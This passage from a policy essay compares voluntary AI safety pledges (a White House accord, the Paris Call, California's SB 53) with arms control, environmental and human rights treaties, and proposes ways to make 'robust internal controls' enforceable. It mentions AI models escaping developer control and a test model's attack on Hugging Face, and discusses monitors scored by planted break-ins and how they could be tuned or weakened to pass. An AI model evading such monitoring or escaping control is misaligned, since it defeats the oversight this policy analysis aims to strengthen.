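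The Paris Call allows a better test of the prediction than most pledges, because some of the leading developers signed it and others did not. OpenAI and Anthropic are on the first lists of signatories, but Google and Meta are not. All four signed the White House accord in September and have to comply with California's law. Suppose that during 2027 OpenAI and Anthropic let outside evaluators examine models still in training, and accept some delay as a result, while Google and Meta do not. If OpenAI and Anthropic had not been doing this before November 2026, the call would probably be part of the reason, especially if they cited it in internal documents.

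Among governments, the clearest counterexample would be a signatory that cited a pledge as its reason for blocking or delaying a model from one of its own companies, or for giving up a useful military system. Another would be the United States or China using the incident channel to report an embarrassing accident that the other could not have discovered. Outsiders might not learn of such a report for years, so the channel could work well even if it seemed to do nothing. More signatures on the Paris Call would be very weak evidence against the prediction.

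### Why the comparison may mislead

Loose promises could work better for AI than for nuclear weapons because companies can sign and carry out a pledge themselves. There are also only a few frontier AI developers, which makes an agreement easier to negotiate and monitor. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said at the Barbados summit that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon lies with two countries and a small number of companies. But the nuclear-weapon states are few too, and two of them have always held most of the warheads. Small numbers help only when those few want an agreement, because nobody else can make one for them.

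The pace of change could help too. In three years, governments moved from encouraging companies to be open about their plans to a text in which some companies commit to shutdown mechanisms, much faster than the NPT's parties moved on disarmament. Political attention has also grown quickly. At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But rapid change also makes agreements go out of date, because a test that governments agree on this year may miss what next year's models can do.

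The best reason for optimism is that governments share a fear of accidents. An AI model that escapes its developer's control may do its first damage at home, so a government has selfish reasons to want better controls, whatever its rivals do. It also gains if its rivals have fewer accidents. By contrast, a government with a nuclear arsenal believes the weapons protect it and sees disarming first as dangerous.

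The Cold War offers some support for this. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, agreed in 1971 to warn each other of accidental or unauthorised nuclear launches, and agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent collisions and dangerous manoeuvres at sea. These promises worked because both sides wanted to keep them and each needed the other's cooperation. The incident channel between the United States and China is a similar arrangement, and it may well prove the most useful of the AI pledges. But the Soviet arsenal grew rapidly while the Cold War agreements were being made, which suggests that cooperation on accidents will not, by itself, slow a race.

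### The ozone precedent

Some treaties that began with loose wording became strict within a few years. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to take "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation, but did not agree to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that scientists suspected of destroying ozone. Negotiators had tried to include limits but failed, mainly because European governments wanted a different kind from the United States and its allies.

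In May 1985, two months after governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to a complete phase-out, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrial countries. Production of the chemicals that the protocol controls has since fallen by about 99%.

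The Vienna Convention would probably have looked like a failure in 1986, before it led to limits on CFCs. The AI texts of 2023 to 2026 might also lead to stronger rules, and the summer's hacking incidents could add pressure for them, as the ozone hole did for CFC limits. But the ozone negotiators had advantages that AI diplomats lack. Their first text was already binding law, and on signing it they asked the UN's environment agency to continue negotiations on CFCs, with a conference in 1987 if possible. They could also measure CFCs in tonnes. Regulators can count the computing power used to train an AI model, as California does, but that is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is.

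The Montreal Protocol also barred its members from importing CFCs from countries outside it, so a country that stayed out lost customers. Macron's proposal on market access would do something similar for AI. Substitutes also mattered. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, could expect to sell them and supported international limits before the Montreal negotiations ended. Frontier AI has no such substitute, because the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones its customers want.

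Even the Montreal Protocol may have changed less at first than its reputation suggests. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that it largely formalised cuts that countries were already prepared to make on their own. Their argument is convincing for the late 1980s, but much less so for the full phase-out, especially in developing countries, which received money from a special fund to pay for it. Focusing on Montreal also risks selecting only the success. The 1992 climate convention began with similarly loose wording, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which followed it and set binding targets.

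### The UN's call for a framework within a year

At the end of the Barbados summit, Guterres called on governments to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks and to develop it within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise carry these out. The next day he told the Security Council that governments should agree on common ways to "evaluate and verify risks" and hold AI companies to account as they do the makers of aircraft and medicines (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

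The call sets a deadline, unlike most of the earlier texts, but it puts no duty on anyone. The summit's closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mainly urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so a successor will have to press governments to meet the deadline. Governments did not keep to an earlier deadline of this kind. In 2023 Guterres asked them to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and in late November 2026 he was still urging them to start negotiating one.

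Governments will have at least two chances to take up the proposal in 2027. The UN's Global Dialogue is due to meet again, in New York, and Britain wants to put international AI standards on the agenda of that year's G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 is more promising because the United States and China are both members, although neither has yet signed a text that would let outsiders inspect its companies' models.

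## Which features make a duty to try enforceable?

António Guterres wants an AI framework within a year, and its drafters will have to decide how firm to make it. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) offers the usual way to describe that choice. It rates an international commitment by obligation (how far it legally binds the parties), precision (how clearly the text defines the conduct it requires) and delegation (how much authority the parties give outsiders to interpret and apply it). A commitment can be high on one and low on another.

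Article VI of the NPT is high on obligation and low on precision and delegation. Abbott and colleagues put the 1985 ozone convention in the same group, and the Montreal Protocol that followed it in a group with high precision. The White House accord is low on obligation and delegation, and precise only about a few steps. SB 53 is high on obligation and delegation, but each company supplies the precision by writing its own framework.

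Precision can also limit delegation, as *The Concept of International Delegation* points out. A judge has little to decide under a precise text but a great deal of power under a vague one backed by a strong court. That may help explain why Britain narrowed its consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction after the Marshall Islands case.

These three ratings leave out how much a promise demands. In the 1990s the "managerial school" of international lawyers observed that states keep most of their treaties although hardly anyone punishes breaches. They concluded that formal enforcement provisions are almost irrelevant, according to Downs in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but explained it by saying that states often write treaties that require little more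 than they would have done anyway. Where a treaty demands a real change, each party gains more by cheating while the others comply, so more demanding promises need stronger enforcement.

This objection applies to every feature below, because parties may promise less when a breach is easier to punish, as OpenAI seems to have done under SB 53.

### Someone to complain and someone to decide

Parties to a shared promise are poor at policing one another. Several UN human rights treaties let one government complain about another's breaches of the treaty, but none did so until 2018, when Qatar complained about the United Arab Emirates. Individuals have filed thousands of complaints under the same treaties. A government that accuses its neighbour risks being accused in return and gains little if it wins, whereas a prisoner who has been tortured has a strong reason to complain.

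President Trump expects the accord's signatories, rather than governments, to enforce it. "They're going to be policing each other," he told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had incidents of their own that summer, which gives them a reason to stay quiet about one another's. People harmed by a model have more reason to act. A class action over the attack on Hugging Face is already under way, and according to Duball it relies on a California law against computer fraud, so the plaintiffs did not need a pledge in order to sue.

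A complaint also needs a judge, and research on human rights treaties gives some idea of how much difference a judge makes. In 2002 the law professor Oona Hathaway compared the records of 166 countries over about four decades on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in politics. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better records. But after she controlled for wealth, democracy, war and other influences, ratification no longer predicted better conduct, and in several comparisons it was associated with worse conduct. She suggested that governments get credit for ratifying a treaty, which can relieve the pressure on them to change.

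Hathaway's result depends on how well anyone can measure abuse. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that human rights monitors had become stricter over the years, so a country could improve and still get the same score. After correcting for this, he found that countries that had ratified the UN convention against torture had better records than those that had not.

Beth Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) goes further in explaining when treaties work. Simmons modelled why governments ratify, to separate a treaty's effect from the intentions of those who join it, and then examined specific practices such as torture, unfair trials and the schooling of girls. The improvements were mostly modest, and were clearest in countries between dictatorship and settled democracy. People there still had rights to win, and could use the treaty in local courts and campaigns.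 People in stable dictatorships had no independent courts to turn to, while stable democracies mostly protected these rights already. All three groups had much the same international monitoring committees, so the difference probably came from what people could do at home. The Urgenda ruling on Dutch emissions fits this pattern.

### Dates, reports and reasons

If a duty specifies when a step must be taken, an outsider can prove a breach by checking dates. The ICJ found against Uruguay by comparing the dates of its permits with those of its notices, and six AI companies published safety frameworks in the month their Seoul pledge fell due. But drafters tend to attach dates to things they know they can finish, such as hiring an auditor under the White House accord.

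Duties to report work partly by letting outsiders make comparisons. Since the late 1980s, American law has required factories to report each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, but it does not require them to release less. The government publishes the figures. By 1999, reported releases of the chemicals on the original list had fallen by nearly half. Disclosure does not explain the whole drop, since other environmental laws became stricter and some firms changed how they estimated their releases. Still, neighbours and investors could compare how many pounds of the same chemical different plants released. AI safety frameworks are harder to compare because each company defines its own danger levels.

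A duty to give reasons also helps make a duty to try enforceable, because it creates a record that others can test, as a Belgian judge tested AstraZeneca's excuses. A party that doesn't have to give reasons can change its explanation later.

### Outside checks

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was a long test of a promise without outside checks. After a gas leak killed thousands of people at Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical makers wanted to restore public trust. Their trade association started the programme in 1988, with codes that committed members to keep improving on pollution and safety. Every member had to join, but companies assessed their own progress.

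Andrew King and Michael Lenox published the best-known study of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in 2000. They followed more than 3,000 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, weighting each plant's releases by how poisonous they were. Members improved more slowly than non-members, but firms choose whether to belong to a trade association, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

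Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger dealt with that problem in 2013, using a statistical method meant to remove the effect of firms choosing to join. Their data covered 3,278 plants from 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Members' plants produced 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so membership set plants back by three to four years of the industry's normal progress. As with Hathaway's treaties, the promise may have led to members facing somewhat less scrutiny.

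The same two economists also studied accidents, which the programme seems to have reduced. They estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69%. The programme had no better enforcement for accidents than for emissions, so the most likely explanation for the difference is self-interest. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and may kill its own staff, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. AI companies have a similar incentive to prevent failures that damage their own products, and a weaker one to prevent a test model from breaking into someone else's server.

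In 2005 the association made outside certification compulsory. Both pollution studies end before then, so they cover only the uncertified programme. Certifiers examine how a company manages pollution and safety, so a plant could pass without polluting less.

Better evidence on outside checks comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where large factories had to commission pollution audits and chose and paid their own auditors. In a 2013 paper, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported on 473 plants they had studied with the state regulator over two years. For about half the plants, chosen at random, the regulator assigned the auditor, paid the fee from a central fund and had some readings retaken. Auditors under the old system often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Auditors under the new system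 were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution.

The accord's arrangement is closer to the old system in Gujarat, since each company hires its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord also leaves open who is qualified, what independence means and how to handle conflicts of interest, so a firm could assess controls it had helped to design. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would benefit from rules that kept out less established competitors. The Gujarat results suggest the complaint is right anyway, and that who pays the auditor matters at least as much as the auditor's qualifications.

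### Going backwards, paying for it, and leverage

A rule against going backwards replaces a hard question (is this party doing enough?) with an easier one (is it doing less than before?). American labour law has such a rule. In *NLRB v. Katz* (1962) the Supreme Court held that an employer breaks its duty to bargain if, before talks reach a deadlock, it changes wages or conditions that are under negotiation. The union does not have to prove bad faith, and payslips will usually show the change. The Paris Agreement has a similar rule that each climate target must go beyond the last. No such rule applied when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, or when Britain raised its ceiling on warheads. The disadvantage is that a party that cannot retreat has a reason to start low, for example by announcing a weak first target that it can easily improve on.

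Remedies matter because a promise that costs money to keep is worth breaking if there are no consequences. Rechtschaffen (2000), reviewing the enforcement of American environmental law, found that deterrence works and that compliance suffers without meaningful sanctions. The sanction has to match what the party saves by breaking the promise. Suppose that California's attorney general had an even chance of discovering and proving a breach of SB 53. The maximum fine is $1 million, so the expected fine for one violation would be at most $500,000, and a company that considered only the fine would gain by skipping any safeguard that cost more. Under the EU's AI Act, the same calculation for a company with a turnover of €10 billion gives €150 million. Bad publicity and repeated violations would raise both figures, but the Californian one is small for a frontier developer.

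Where no court can order a remedy, a party may still have leverage if it can withhold something the other side wants. The political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton compared human rights agreements with trade agreements in 177 states between 1972 and 2002. Trade agreements that made benefits depend on respect for human rights reduced repression, whereas human rights agreements with no benefits to withhold mostly did not. The non-nuclear states had similar leverage until 1995, when they gave up their vote over the NPT's future. A union's leverage is much more durable because it can strike again at the next contract.

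### Six promises compared

| Feature | Article VI | Paris Agreement | US bargaining law | SB 53 | September 2026 accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone entitled to complain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge with jurisdiction | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dated steps | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reports and reasons | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
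| Independent verification | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Rule against going backwards | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Remedy | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Something to withhold | Until 1995 | No | Yes | No | Partly | Not yet |

Some of these ratings are debatable. The Paris Agreement gets "partly" for having a judge because a few governments have accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction over climate disputes, and "partly" for verification because experts review countries' reports. The accord gets "partly" for leverage because Congress could turn its steps into law, which the signatories acknowledged, according to webindia123.

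The accord does better than Article VI although it is not law, mainly because of the dates the White House published in December. The only feature Article VI clearly has is a right to complain, which is of little use without somewhere to take the complaint. A judge would also need evidence, usually from reports or an outside inspector. Leverage is the only feature that has worked without most of the others, as it did in 1995.

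A promise can also score well and still change little. The Paris Agreement has more of these features than SB 53, but governments accepted them on the understanding that they would choose their own targets, a trade that Downs and colleagues would predict. American bargaining law scores highest, yet many new unions still wait years for a contract.

### Rewriting "robust internal controls"

As the accord stands, an outsider could prove that a company lacked "robust internal controls" only if it had almost none. The table shows invented wording that tightens the promise one change at a time.

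| Change | Added wording | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name the control and the models | Monitor every model that can run code or reach a network, in training, testing and use | Computing power and staff; monitoring may be the wrong control in two years |
| Set a test | The monitoring must flag at least 90 of 100 simulated break-ins | Companies may tune their monitors to the test |
| Fix dates and publish | Run the test every three months and publish the score within 15 days | A low score helps attackers and gives opponents ammunition |
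| Change who runs it | The government's task force picks the evaluator, and a common fund pays | Fees, a risk of leaks, and few qualified evaluators |
| Stop quiet weakening | The company may lower the pass mark only if the task force agrees | An outdated test is harder to drop, and rivals outside the accord have no such limit |
| Add a complainant, a court and a remedy | Anyone whose systems a model enters may sue, and a judge may cut off the model's network access until it passes | Companies may refuse to sign or insist on a lower pass mark |

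OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its monitoring did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Under the accord's present wording, the company could still argue that its controls were robust overall. Under the first change, which names the control, its admission would prove a breach. But outsiders would still depend on the company to admit the failure. They could prove a breach themselves only after the fourth change, when anyone could see that an independent evaluator's score of 84 was below 90.

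The choice of number matters as much as having one. If a rule required staff to review every alert within a day, a company could comply by making its monitor less sensitive. Suppose its models take two million actions a day and the monitor flags one in a thousand. That makes 2,000 alerts, and if each takes five minutes to review, the company needs 21 people working eight-hour days. If it makes the monitor flag a tenth as many actions, it needs only three.

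A test with planted break-ins is harder to cheat in this way, because a less sensitive monitor would miss more of them. The pass mark also separates good monitors from bad ones fairly well. If the attempts are independent of one another, a monitor that catches 95% of them would score below 90 in about 1% of tests, and one that catches 80% would pass in fewer than 1%. With four tests a year, the better monitor would fail about once every 22 years, so the rule should allow a prompt retest. The test would not show whether a monitor catches kinds of break-in that the evaluator had not thought of.

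The companies would probably accept the first change, and perhaps a test they ran themselves. They have already agreed to dates. The last two changes would be much harder to get, because the companies wrote the accord and face no vote or strike that could force them to accept more.

### The case for leaving a duty open

Some of the drawbacks in the table are good reasons to keep a duty vague. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argue that governments and firms often sensibly prefer softer commitments because these are quicker to negotiate, leave the parties more freedom and let them cooperate before they know what the right rule is.

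The last of these is the most persuasive for AI. A test that catches this year's models may be useless against next year's, whereas what counts as "robust" can become stricter as the technology improves. The ICJ used an open standard in this way when it held that governments must now do more because the climate science is settled. In 1992 the lawyer and economist Louis Kaplow argued more generally that precise rules take more work to write and open standards take more work each time someone applies them, so a rule is worth writing when the same situation arises often. This favours an open standard for deciding whether to release a frontier model, since a developer releases only a few a year, and precise rules for monitoring its models, which may take millions of actions a day.

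Open wording also attracts more signatures, whereas the strict treaty banning nuclear weapons has no nuclear-armed members. But having many signatories matters less when a few parties control most of the danger, as the six companies that signed the accord do. A text that everyone can sign may also impose no obligations, and the New Delhi declaration, which has more than 80 signatories, imposes almost none.

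Precise rules can also encourage box-ticking. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the engine cleanly only during the test. American regulators found in 2015 that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. The case is a strong argument against relying on one predictable test, but only a weak argument against precise limits. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring cars on ordinary roads, and regulators could prove the breach because the limit was a number. The rules also backed that limit with a broader ban on devices that defeated the emissions controls.

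The main weakness in the case for open wording is that somebody has to decide what the words require. Belgian and American judges did that for "best efforts". Nobody does it for "robust", so for now the word means whatever each company decides. Parties could keep flexible wording and still let a judge interpret it, but most that ask for open wording also avoid judges.

The Paris Agreement makes the procedure firm and leaves the substance open, while Volkswagen's regulators backed a precise limit with an open-ended ban. The companies could combine these approaches in the accord by keeping "robust" as the general duty and agreeing to add each test to it once outside evaluators consider it reliable. They could decide on additions on a fixed date each year, a step that AstraZeneca's first contract with the EU lacked.
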